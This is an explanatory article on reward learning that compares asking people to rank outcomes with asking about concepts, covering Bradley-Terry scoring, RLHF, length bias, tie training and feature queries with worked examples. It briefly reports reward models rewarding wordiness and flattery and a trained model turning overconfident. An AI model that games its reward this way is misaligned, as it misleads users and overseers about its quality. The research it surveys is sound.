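# Asking People to Define Concepts or to Rank Outcomes: Two Ways to Teach a Machine What People Value

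## Two kinds of question to put to a person

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which a system estimates what people want from their judgments rather than from a goal that a programmer wrote. Engineers use it when the goal is hard to state, as with a driving style that suits a passenger or an answer that helps a patient. They can ask people to judge whole outcomes (this reply is better than that one, this one is unacceptable), or they can ask about the concepts behind those judgments. A concept here is any property that people can name and that affects their judgment, such as honesty or distance from an obstacle.

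### One illness, two replies

*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) asked 100 adults on a campus in Bangalore which of two chatbots' advice they would accept in each of three medical cases. In one case, a 35-year-old man with a cough, a runny nose and a slight fever asks what to do. Both chatbots diagnose a common cold. One follows clinical guidelines and recommends rest, fluids, steam, and paracetamol if the fever passes 100°F. The other prescribes five days of antibiotics, which do nothing against a cold but which Indian doctors often prescribe anyway. Practising physicians helped the researchers write both versions of the conversation. The other two cases, a child's diarrhoea and a tension headache, offered a similar choice. Fifty-four participants chose the over-prescribing chatbot at least two times out of three,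 a majority small enough to be due to chance.

Researchers can also ask people which of the same two replies is more accurate, why the one they chose is better, or what they mean by "accurate". Raghunath and colleagues did ask for reasons, and the answers revealed differences that the choices alone did not. One participant granted that zinc, the guideline treatment for diarrhoea, is well known, but took the other chatbot's advice because it seemed smarter. Another said of antibiotics: "Even if viral, we can take antibiotics, it will help." Both rejected the guidelines, but the first put something else above accuracy, while the second was wrong about which advice was accurate.

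We would expect information to change the second person's mind but not the first's. When the researchers added a sentence to the guideline reply explaining why it did not recommend the usual drug, 85 of 100 new participants preferred that reply. Some participants said the explanation made the chatbot seem educated, so it may have given the reply more authority as well as correcting mistaken beliefs about medicine.

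### From verdicts to a score

"Whose advice would you accept?" calls for a ranking, which is a person's ordering of two or more whole cases from better to worse. A ranking of two cases is called a pairwise comparison. If the researchers had shown a single transcript and asked whether the advice was acceptable, or asked for a mark out of five, they would have collected outcome labels, which are verdicts on one whole case at a time. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert (2025) treats rankings as the common choice and ratings as additional information. A ranking is only relative, so when someone picks between two bad replies, one of them still ranks higher.

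To train on such answers, engineers fit a reward model, a model that gives each case a score meant to match how much people want it. They usually connect scores to choices through the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

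Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Engineers then adjust r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the pairs. Some versions multiply the scores by a number that represents how careful the person is. When this number is very large, the person almost always picks the higher-scoring case, and when it is zero, they pick at random.

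Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this in three steps. Engineers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between its answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Last, they adjust the language model by trial and error so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. In that last step, everything the raters wanted has to reach the language model as one number per answer. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the textbook, lists what that number has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface they used.

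These qualities can conflict. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of research on medical chatbots, notes that replies rated higher for empathy sometimes agreed less with the scientific consensus and had more potential for harm. Asking only "which is better?" would not reveal this conflict. Researchers can put both kinds of question on one form. In an experiment in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people asked two chatbots a health question of their own, then compared the two on six dimensions and also said which they would want next time.

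### A weighted sum and its four unknowns

A simple formula makes it possible to say what each question contributes:

r(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x)

Here x is a case, φ(x) is the list of its feature values, and w is the list of feature weights. A feature is a concept represented in a model as a number or a yes/no value computed from the case. Roboticists often use the formula directly, adding up each feature over every moment of a movement. The reward models in RLHF are large neural networks, but their last step is typically also a weighted sum, over internal numbers that nobody has named.

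Suppose that only two features of the replies about the cold matter: whether the advice is accurate and whether the patient comes away with a treatment. The guideline reply then has the values (1, 0) and the antibiotic reply (0, 1). A person with weights of 1 and 1.5 scores them at 1 and 1.5, which gives a 62% chance of choosing antibiotics under the Bradley-Terry model. A second person believes that antibiotics work on colds, so for this person the values are (1, 0) and (1, 1). With weights of 3 and 0.5, the scores are 3 and 3.5, and the chance is again 62%. The two people would therefore choose between these replies in the same way, even though the first cares more about getting a treatment and the second cares six times as much about accuracy as about getting a treatment.

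A learner may not know which features matter, how to compute each one from a case, how much weight each one carries, or whether the verdict is a weighted sum at all.

Much of the work in robotics has assumed that the first two are already settled. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes this practice, in which designers give the robot its features in advance and it learns only the weights. The designers' list can be incomplete. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to learn extra driving features from pairwise comparisons, and their model predicted people's choices better than one with hand-coded features alone. Verdicts can therefore make up for a missing feature, though someone still has to interpret what the network has learned.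 It is more direct to ask people about features. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked people which of two car trajectories they preferred and then which feature was most responsible for the preference. From the second question, called a feature query, the learner finds out which features matter, but only among those already on the list.

To recognise an accurate reply, a machine needs examples in which a person has marked accuracy as present or absent, or has shown how it varies. Learning only that accuracy matters is not enough. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a robot arm lacks one feature relevant to its task, such as the distance to a laptop. A person first teaches it that feature separately, and the feature is then added to the reward and given a weight.

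Comparisons of whole cases work well for finding the weights if the cases differ in the relevant features and the person notices the differences, but people often miss them. In an example from *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a user shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee and pays little attention to how close it comes to a bystander. The demonstrations are then good evidence about some features but misleading about that distance. To fix this, the researchers have the robot offer two paths that differ in the neglected distance and tell the user to look at it, which makes a question about outcomes much more like one about a concept. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) go further by asking not only which of two mushrooms a person prefers, but also which one's colour and which one's size, and so learn which value of each feature the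 person prefers.

All of this assumes that a weighted sum is the right form. Peng and colleagues themselves note that it can fail when a person prefers a football to a basketball but has no separate opinion about bounciness, colour or size. It can also fail when a feature matters more in some situations than in others, as brevity might in a medical emergency. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) addresses this second problem by showing people two situations and asking in which one a particular feature is better respected. Concept answers alone can't reveal that the sum is the wrong form, so researchers also have to collect verdicts on whole cases and check whether the concept answers add up to them.

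### What it takes to define a concept

A person defining a concept for a machine could be doing any of four different things, each of which supplies something the others may not.

A person can name the concept, as when a patient says that accuracy decided their judgment. They can also label cases for it. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three doctors read a physician's reply and a ChatGPT 3.5 reply to each of 70 drug questions from a hospital and marked any reply that contained false information. Labels like these can train a feature to predict the concept, and a concept bottleneck model bases its verdict only on such predicted concepts. A person can also teach the concept by example, which lets them look for cases that make it plain, whereas a labeller takes whichever case comes next.

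Lastly, a person can write a definition of the concept. Krichevsky and colleagues did this for "quality of information", which they defined by eight aspects, including scientific validity and a balanced view of risks and benefits. A rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring a case, extends the same idea. Definitions are hardest to write for value-relevant concepts such as harm or fairness, because applying these concepts partly involves judging something good or bad, and whoever defines "harmful" decides some of those judgments in advance.

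### Reliability, cost and new cases

To compare the two kinds of question, we need to know how reliably people answer them, how much the answers cost, and how well the trained model does on cases the questions didn't cover.

For new cases, the cleanest measurements come from simulation, where the true weights are known. Basu and colleagues checked how close the learned weights came to the true ones, and how much true reward a simulated car lost when it drove using the learned weights in test environments. Real people have no true weights to look up, so researchers have to test whether the learned weights predict choices held back from training, or let people judge the resulting behaviour.

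Collecting preferences takes money and effort. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, and expects buyers to throw out much of the first batches. The effort is easier to overlook. In *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, Robertson, Albiston and colleagues (2023) studied families in two American school districts who had to submit a ranked list of schools. The form is short, but to fill it in well, parents had to learn about any schools they didn't already know and turn vague needs into an order. Parents with fewer resources found this harder.

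Reliability is usually measured by inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different people give the same answer to the same question, often corrected for chance. Krichevsky and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Their three doctors reached 0.943 when judging which reply was better, but only 0.486 when judging whether a reply contained false information, perhaps partly because some of them counted omissions as errors. Written definitions did not guarantee agreement. "Quality of information" and "quality of language" both had one, but the doctors reached 0.789 on the first and −0.160, worse than chance, on the second. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), physicians who checked chatbot replies against written criteria disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, most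 of which had just two graders.

These numbers favour the outcome question, but they don't by themselves show that it works better. The doctors in the drug study recognised the chatbot's reply in at least 69 of 70 pairs, although the researchers had removed the obvious signs. The doctors' high agreement (an alpha of 0.943) may therefore mean that the physicians' replies were plainly better, or that the doctors all distrusted a machine.

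A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, point out that annotators can agree with one another while misreading the concept in the same way. In an education example from *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), annotators may agree closely on which students are engaged, but a system trained on their labels will still miss the students who are engaged but quiet.

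Asking about concepts one at a time doesn't protect against this. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed scores for 1,600 machine-written summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Each panel was consistent, and the reliability of its average coherence scores was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. Yet the correlation between the two panels' coherence scores was 0.04, and the correlation was no higher than 0.072 for any quality. The experts' scores depended on which system had written the summary, while the crowdworkers' scores depended mainly on which article it summarised. The experts had also seen one another's first scores before giving their final ones, so the panels differed in procedure as well as skill, and nothing in the data proves the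 experts right. Still, two nearly unrelated sets of scores can't both measure coherence well.

A confident tone can distort both kinds of answer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that people prefer more assertive replies, that assertiveness also skews their judgments of whether a reply contains errors, and that overall preference scores underweight factual accuracy. Judgments of accuracy can at least be checked against an outside standard, such as a clinical guideline, but there is often no such standard for which reply is better. Harvey and colleagues caution that agreement may not even be a meaningful measure for preferences. Two patients who choose different replies to the same question may both be correctly reporting what they want.

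## What a ranking tells a learner and what it leaves out

A system learns from a person's preference by changing its weights. Suppose a patient compares two replies to the same question. One is correct and 200 words long, and the other is wrong and 100 words long. The system measures correctness (1 or 0) and length in hundreds of words, so the replies have the values (1, 2) and (0, 1). The weights on correctness and length both start at zero.

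The two replies then score the same, and the Bradley-Terry model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. The patient picks the correct one. If P is the predicted chance of that choice, the loss to be minimised, −log P (the cross-entropy loss), is 0.69 here, and a perfect prediction would bring it to zero. To reduce it, the learner updates the weights:

w(new) = w(old) + η · (1 − P) · (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected))

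The engineer sets η, the step size. The factor 1 − P makes surprising answers change the weights more than expected ones. The last factor is the difference between the two replies' features, which here is (1, 1). With a step size of 1, both weights rise to 0.5, the correct reply leads by one point, its predicted chance rises to 73%, and the loss falls to 0.31. Real training takes much smaller steps and averages them over many pairs. In a neural reward model, the same procedure also adjusts the layers that compute the features.

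The patient may have cared only about correctness, but the update still raised the weight on length by the same amount because the answer didn't include a reason.

### At most one bit

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. It carries a full bit only if the learner thought both answers equally likely. If the learner was already 90% sure, with well-calibrated confidence, the answer carries 0.47 bits on average. A full ranking of k cases has k! possible orders, so it carries at most log₂(k!) bits, which is about 2.6 for three cases and 4.6 for four. A ranking of four cases settles six pairs but carries fewer than six bits, because some of the answers follow from others. For example, someone who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C.

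Graded answers can hold more information than a plain choice between two responses. Annotators for early versions of Claude used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which allows up to three bits per answer. According to Lambert, though, almost everyone reduces such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

A learner can recover some of that strength from people's mistakes. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, describe a learner that keeps a probability for every possible set of weights. It draws two items, decides which person to ask, gets an answer, and uses Bayes' theorem to favour the weights that predicted it. A person who never errs always picks the better item, however small the difference, so the learner finds out the order but nothing about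 the gap. A person who sometimes confuses items of similar value reveals more. If they pick A over B 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model puts the gap at one point. Barnett and colleagues found that asking the less reliable person is often more informative. Estimating the gap this way takes repeated answers, however, and their learner knows in advance how error-prone each person is.

### Judging without a vocabulary

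Rankings became standard mainly because they are easy for people to give, even though each one contains little information. Lambert shows students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different chatbots, and asks which is better. There is no correct answer, and few readers could list the qualities that make a goldfish poem good, but most can choose. People can also recognise the better of two answers when they couldn't have written either.

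Comparisons also have an advantage over marks out of five. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, cite experiments in which people found relative judgments easier than absolute ones and gave more consistent answers. Someone giving marks has to remember what a "three" meant an hour ago, and that standard can drift.

The person doesn't need to name the features, and in principle neither does the engineer. In an early test of this, the driving study by Katz and colleagues, 15 licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of simulated manoeuvres. The researchers used the answers to train one neural feature on top of four hand-coded ones (lane keeping, speed, heading and distance from the other car). On 75 further pairs, the extra feature made predictions more accurate for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-coded features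 already predicted best.

It is less clear what the network had learned. Katz and colleagues could inspect the learned feature only by varying one input at a time. For one driver, its value was highest when the car pointed straight down the road, so it overlapped with the hand-coded heading feature. The comparisons had produced a better predictor, but the driver would not recognise what it had learned as a concept.

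Bewley and colleagues later made the learned structure readable by training decision trees on comparisons of simulated flights. Each tree had about 20 final branches, and each branch assigned a reward to a range of situations. The trees did about as well as neural networks, and an engineer can read through their rules. But the rules could only split situations by features that the researchers had supplied.

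### What is the person comparing?

In robotics, people often compare short clips of behaviour rather than finished outcomes. Researchers then have to assume what makes one clip better, and most assumed that people add up the reward inside each clip and tend to prefer the larger sum. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) challenged this with an example. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and stops just before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the larger sum, because the scrape lowers the reward in the second and the crash in the first hasn't happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

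Knox and colleagues proposed that people respond to regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, it is

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward obtainable from that point on. Suppose a robot loses one point per step and stands five steps from its goal, so that V(start) is −5. Two steps towards the goal leave it three steps away, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps in the wrong direction leave it seven steps away, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a sum of −2, so the older model predicts a coin toss. The regret model predicts that 98% of answers will favour the first.

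To see which model fits real people better, the researchers taught volunteers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The difference between the models is modest, with regret giving people's actual choices a typical probability of 57% and summed reward giving them 54%. With plenty of data, both models led to near-optimal driving in the game, and regret mainly helped when data was scarce. The volunteers had learned the game's rewards beforehand, which made good play easier to recognise than it would be in most real tasks.

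Their mathematical argument is harder to dismiss. If we add two points to every step in the robot example, each step earns +1 instead of −1. Clips of equal length all gain the same amount, so the summed-reward model predicts the same answers when people compare them. But the robot now does best by never reaching the goal. No number of these comparisons could distinguish the two reward functions under the summed-reward model, whereas the regret model predicts different answers for each function.

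Later work has mostly tried to refine the two models. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people answer by regret but engineers fit summed reward. The learned function then measures how much worse an action is than the best one, rather than its reward. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) adds the person's own estimate of what will follow to the reward in the clip. This is meant to separate goals from beliefs, so that a mistaken belief, like that of the patient who thinks antibiotics cure colds, isn't read as a goal. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to bring people's answers into line with the assumed model, and *SP3O* (2026) takes a position between summed reward and regret. Which model to use for clips remains an open question. The choice matters less for chatbots, because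 the two models agree when both options start from the same point and run to the end. Two complete replies to one prompt meet that condition if the conversation stops there.

### When correctness and length rise together

The more common ambiguity is about features. Suppose that in every pair the learner sees, the correct reply is also 100 words longer. Then the sets of weights below all make the same predictions.

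| Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Chance of choosing correct and long over wrong and short | Chance of choosing correct and short over wrong and long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | −2 | 73% | 99% |

A million pairs of the first kind would not help to choose between the rows.

In real data, length and correctness don't always go together, but Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that a larger dataset generally won't teach a model to separate them. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs with much the same loss but without a separate reward model. In their analysis, an accidental feature such as length can gain weight in two ways. Chosen replies may be longer on average, or length may correlate with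 correctness, so that some of the weight that belongs to correctness goes to length. Both effects come from the kind of pairs collected, so adding more pairs of the same kind won't remove either one.

If people answered exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes and the learner measured correctness perfectly, enough varied pairs would bring the weight on length to zero. Length keeps its weight when it helps predict people's answers better than the learner's measure of correctness can alone. This is probably the norm, because correctness is harder to measure than length.

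*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post on the same work, describes a small neural network tested on pairs in which the accidental correlation from training was reversed. Its accuracy stayed at about 25%, worse than guessing, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. In another experiment, a small language model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which was better, but details such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby almost always favored the better hotel during training. The model chose correctly 92% of the time when that correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it, and 64% when they reversed it.

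In both cases the researchers planted the correlation themselves. Evidence from ordinary preference data is messier but supports the same conclusion. *UNMASK* (2026) reports an automatic search through RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected replies used to test reward models. The search identified length and formatting as cues without being told to look for them, though it found nothing in one of the collection's six parts. A reward model could exploit these cues, but the search doesn't prove that any model does. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* describes reward models that do exploit such cues, including wordiness, an agreeable tone and flattery.

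The direction of the bias can also vary. Many studies have found that reward models favour long replies, but in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), standard reward models gave longer mathematical answers markedly lower scores. Those longer answers may really have been worse. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses a cleaner test, comparing the scores of two rewrites of the same reply that differ in length but keep the content.

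### Choosing better pairs

An engineer who knows that a reward model favours long replies could subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this while training a small language model. The replies became shorter but overconfident, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused both problems. Training had shifted from one accidental feature, length, to another, overconfidence. The researchers also surveyed 30 published fixes for such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than replaced by another.

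Defenders of rankings can answer that the problem is the choice of pairs. Comparing a short correct reply with a long wrong one would help a lot to distinguish between the rows in the table above. The patient would still only say which reply is better, though one could also ask which feature decided the choice. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends deliberate interventions like this when collecting data. Engineers can sometimes build such pairs automatically. In an example from Lambert, a model describes the ocean twice, once with an instruction to write in lower case and once without it. A simple program then checks which description follows the instruction, and that one becomes the preferred reply.

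Pairs like these work only for features that somebody already suspects. To get around this, Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good replies with the winner labeled at random. Suppose both replies are correct but the model scores the longer one two points higher. The loss is 0.13 if the random label picks the longer reply and 2.13 if it picks the shorter one. The average is 1.13, whereas equal scores would give 0.69. Training therefore pulls the two scores together, and since the replies are equally correct, it must do this by reducing the weight on length. Ties also reduce the weight on any other accidental feature that differs between the replies, even one that nobody has thought of. A tie is a much tighter constraint than an ordinary preference because it requires the two scores to be equal, not just one to be higher than the other.

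In the hotel experiment, adding ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from 64% to 87% and left ordinary accuracy at 92%. The choice of ties also matters. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) started with a model trained on ordinary comparisons and chose the ties whose two options the model scored most differently. In a similar hotel task, accuracy under the reversed correlation was 92.1% with 500 of these ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. The gain was smaller with real text. When the researchers inserted emojis into pairs of safe and unsafe replies as a misleading cue, accuracy was 68.4% with chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones.

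In these experiments, the researchers knew which options were equally good because they had defined what made an option good. With ordinary replies, a person has to judge that two are equal, and if length sways that judgment, a long weak reply may be rated equal to a short good one. A reader of the post raised a version of this problem, and its authors agreed that ties can't improve a model beyond the most careful judgment available. How to build reliable ties from natural data is still an open question.

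## Asking which feature decided a preference

Asking the patient is a more direct way to find out whether length swayed the choice. Basu and colleagues show a person two clips of a simulated car in the same traffic and ask which is better. After each comparison, they ask which feature decided the choice, and the person picks from a list of seven that includes speed, heading and distance from other cars. They call this second question a feature query, and the comparison and feature query together a rich query.

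The Bradley-Terry model covers the first answer. For the second, the learner needs another formula, which gives the chance that a person will name each feature:

P(person names feature f) = exp(β · w_f · |d_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β · wᵢ · |dᵢ|)

Here w_f is the weight on feature f, d_f is the difference between the two clips on that feature, and β is the person's consistency, the same kind of multiplier that some versions of the Bradley-Terry model use. The product w_f · |d_f| is how much the feature contributes to the gap between the two scores. A person may therefore not name speed because they don't care about it, or because both cars drove at about the same speed. As written, the formula works only if more of each feature is better, because a strongly disliked feature would have a negative weight and come out as the least likely answer.

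Like the learner that Barnett and colleagues describe, this one updates a probability for each candidate set of weights by Bayes' theorem. Here both answers count, and the learner rescales the results so that they sum to one:

new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × P(choice | w) × P(named feature | w)

### A worked update

Suppose there are only two features, distance from other cars and speed, and two candidate sets of weights. A cautious passenger puts a weight of 0.8 on distance and 0.2 on speed, and a hurried passenger does the reverse. The learner's prior gives each set a probability of 0.5, and β is 2.5 for both kinds of answer.

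In the first pair, car A keeps one unit further from other cars than car B and also drives one unit faster. A leads by one point under either set of weights, so a cautious passenger and a hurried one each have a 92% chance of choosing it, and the choice doesn't help the learner tell them apart. A cautious passenger would then name distance as the deciding feature with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0.5)), or 82%, and a hurried one with probability 18%. If the passenger names distance, the learner's belief that the passenger is cautious rises from 50% to 82%.

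In the second pair, A keeps one unit further away than B but drives one unit slower. A scores 0.6 higher than B for the cautious passenger and 0.6 lower for the hurried one, so their chances of choosing A are 82% and 18%. A plain choice of A therefore raises the belief that the passenger is cautious to 82%, the same level that the feature answer produced with the first pair.

| Pair | Belief in "cautious" after choosing A | After naming distance only | After both, treated as independent | After both, if the reason must support the choice |
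|---|---|---|---|---|
| A further away and faster | 50% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| A further away but slower | 82% | 82% | 95% | 82% |

The last two columns differ because Basu and colleagues treat the two answers as independent once the weights are known, so someone who picks the wrong clip can still tell the learner which feature matters. They mention an alternative in which people only name features that favour the clip they chose. A passenger who picked A from the second pair could then only name distance, because no other feature favours A. Naming it would add no information, and a learner that moved to 95% would be counting the same evidence twice. With seven features, several would usually favour the chosen clip, so the overlap between the two answers should be smaller in the real system.

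A feature query is most useful when one option is better in several ways at once. In that case, a comparison doesn't show whether correctness or length decided the preference. When the options force a trade-off, a well-chosen comparison can provide much of the same information.

### Choosing the pair to show

The learner picks its own questions, which makes this a case of active learning. Basu and colleagues had a stock of 7,000 pairs, and at each step the learner chose the one with the largest expected "volume removed". An answer removes belief from a set of weights in proportion to how unlikely those weights made it. Since the learner doesn't know the answer in advance, it averages over the possible answers, and the result simplifies to

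expected volume removed = 1 − Σ (predicted probability of each answer)²

This is largest when the learner assigns every answer the same probability. For the comparison in the trade-off pair above, it is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, the maximum for a question with two answers.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved a year later that the rule has a flaw. If the learner shows the same clip twice, the person picks at random, both answers have a probability of one half, and the expected volume removed is again 0.5, so a useless question gets the highest possible score. Nearly identical options also cause trouble, such as asking whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, notes that volume removal often produces very similar options.

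Bıyık and colleagues propose asking the question that maximises information gain, which is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty when giving it. For two identical clips, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the trade-off pair, it is about 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits, because either passenger would answer fairly confidently. In their tests, learning was faster with this rule, and users found its questions easier.

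Basu and colleagues had already found that learning improved when simulated people could skip the feature question if no feature stood out. In one example, the probability the learner assigned to weights close to the true ones rose from 0.6 to 0.8. But when they also had the learner account for skips in choosing its questions, that probability fell to 0.23. A more accurate model of people should have helped, and they suspected that the volume rule was the cause.

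### Twenty queries, forty answers

They first tested rich queries on simulated people with 20 different sets of true weights, allowing up to 40 queries. When the simulated people answered perfectly, rich queries beat plain comparisons on all four measures of accuracy. The evidence was strongest for the probability the learner gave the true weights, and much weaker for how closely its single best guess matched them. The feature answers may therefore have increased the learner's confidence more than they improved its best guess.

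The researchers then simulated people who made mistakes. To make the mistakes realistic, they used a small pilot to estimate how consistently real people compare clips. The estimated consistency was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons accompanied by a feature query. If one clip is truly better by one point, a person with a consistency of 1.6 picks it 83% of the time, and a person with a consistency of 5.65 almost always picks it.

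Being asked for a reason may make people look harder, and participants in the pilot thought it did. But the two methods also chose different pairs. Basu and colleagues point out that theirs favoured clips that differed only slightly overall and on very few features, which may have made them easier to compare. The model also predicts choices from consistency multiplied by the gap in score, so people who are right 83% of the time on gaps 3.5 times smaller would also get a consistency estimate of about 5.65, without being more accurate. Showing the same pairs to two groups, and asking only one for reasons, would separate these explanations. The simulations with mistakes used a different consistency for each method, so part of the advantage for rich queries may have come from the pilot's estimates.

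The test with real people had ten participants, all students with at least a year of driving experience. Each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 rich queries, and the learner fitted a separate set of weights to each type of answer. The participants then saw how a car would drive under each set of weights in ten new traffic situations. They chose the car trained on rich queries 74% of the time and rated it higher for matching what they wanted and for combining safety with efficiency.

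That is a large margin, though each person's ten choices all compared the same two sets of weights, so the result rests on ten pairs of trained cars rather than a hundred. A bigger problem is that the two methods were given the same number of queries but not the same number of answers. A rich query asks two questions but counts as one, so the method that used rich queries had 40 answers to learn from and the other had 20. A choice among seven features can carry up to 2.8 bits on top of the single bit from comparing the clips. It would be surprising if the extra answers hadn't helped. The second question may take little extra effort, since the person has already watched both clips and thought about them. To settle that, researchers would need to match the two methods on time instead of on the number of queries.

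### Words and documents

*Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2006), which Basu and colleagues cite as a forerunner, provides some evidence on time. The researchers wanted to sort news stories and online posts by topic, using words and short phrases as features. They asked people whether a document was about, say, Hurricane Mitch, and also whether a word such as "Mitch" would help to tell that topic from others.

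Eight people labelled words and documents for five sorting problems. Labelling a word took 2.8 seconds on average, and labelling a document took 14.3. They agreed fairly well about the words, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.68. To check their answers, the researchers used the full labelled collection to calculate the 20 most useful words for each problem. The participants found 65% of these, and 58% of the words they marked as useful were on the list. For a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents, the figures were 38% and 35%.

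The researchers then replayed the recorded answers in simulated training. After each new document, the learner presented ten words and multiplied by ten the counts of any the person had marked as useful. The scores below are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of relevant documents that the classifier finds with the share of its selections that are relevant.

| Problem | 7 documents | 7 documents plus words | 22 documents |
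|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Labelling words as well as documents always helped when the number of documents was the same. The two approaches are closer when compared by labelling time. At the average speeds, labelling seven documents and up to 50 words would take about four minutes, while labelling 22 documents would take a little over five. On four of the five problems, labelling the 22 documents gave slightly better results. The exception was Hurricane Mitch, where a single name separated the topic from other storms and the learner was very slow to discover that name by itself.

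A person can know which features matter without being able to judge whole cases. One participant with no background in finance often confused stories about earnings with stories about acquisitions, yet found 14 of the 20 useful words for the earnings topic. A person can also miss an important feature because they have never seen it in use. Another participant rejected "ct" as irrelevant to earnings, and realised only on reading the documents that it stood for "cents".

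Most of the benefit also came early. For Hurricane Mitch, asking about words after the first ten rounds added little, and with 1,000 labelled documents the classifiers did best using every word. *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) later introduced DUALIST, an annotation tool that accepts labels for words and documents together and retrains fast enough for interactive use.

### What people leave unsaid

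Basu and colleagues ask for the single most important feature. Peng and colleagues have two ways of getting more information from each pair, and they tested both on imaginary mushrooms with six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell).

The first is to ask for a preference on every feature as well as on the whole mushroom. The model scores each value of each feature, and training minimises a joint loss:

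loss = (1 − λ) × (loss on whole mushrooms) + λ × (loss on single features)

Both parts are the cross-entropy loss used for ordinary comparisons. λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the feature answers count. A value of 0.5 worked best.

The second way is to ask people to describe, in their own words, which features were important, and assume that the features they leave out were irrelevant. If someone prefers a mushroom because it is less poisonous and doesn't mention size, they should still prefer it if the two mushrooms swapped sizes, so the learner adds the swapped pair to its data with the same winner. If a person names one feature out of six and the mushrooms differ on all the others, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to arrange the remaining five, so one answer becomes 32 training pairs. In the medical example, if a patient said that only correctness mattered, the learner would add the pair missing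 from the data, in which a short correct reply beats a long wrong one.

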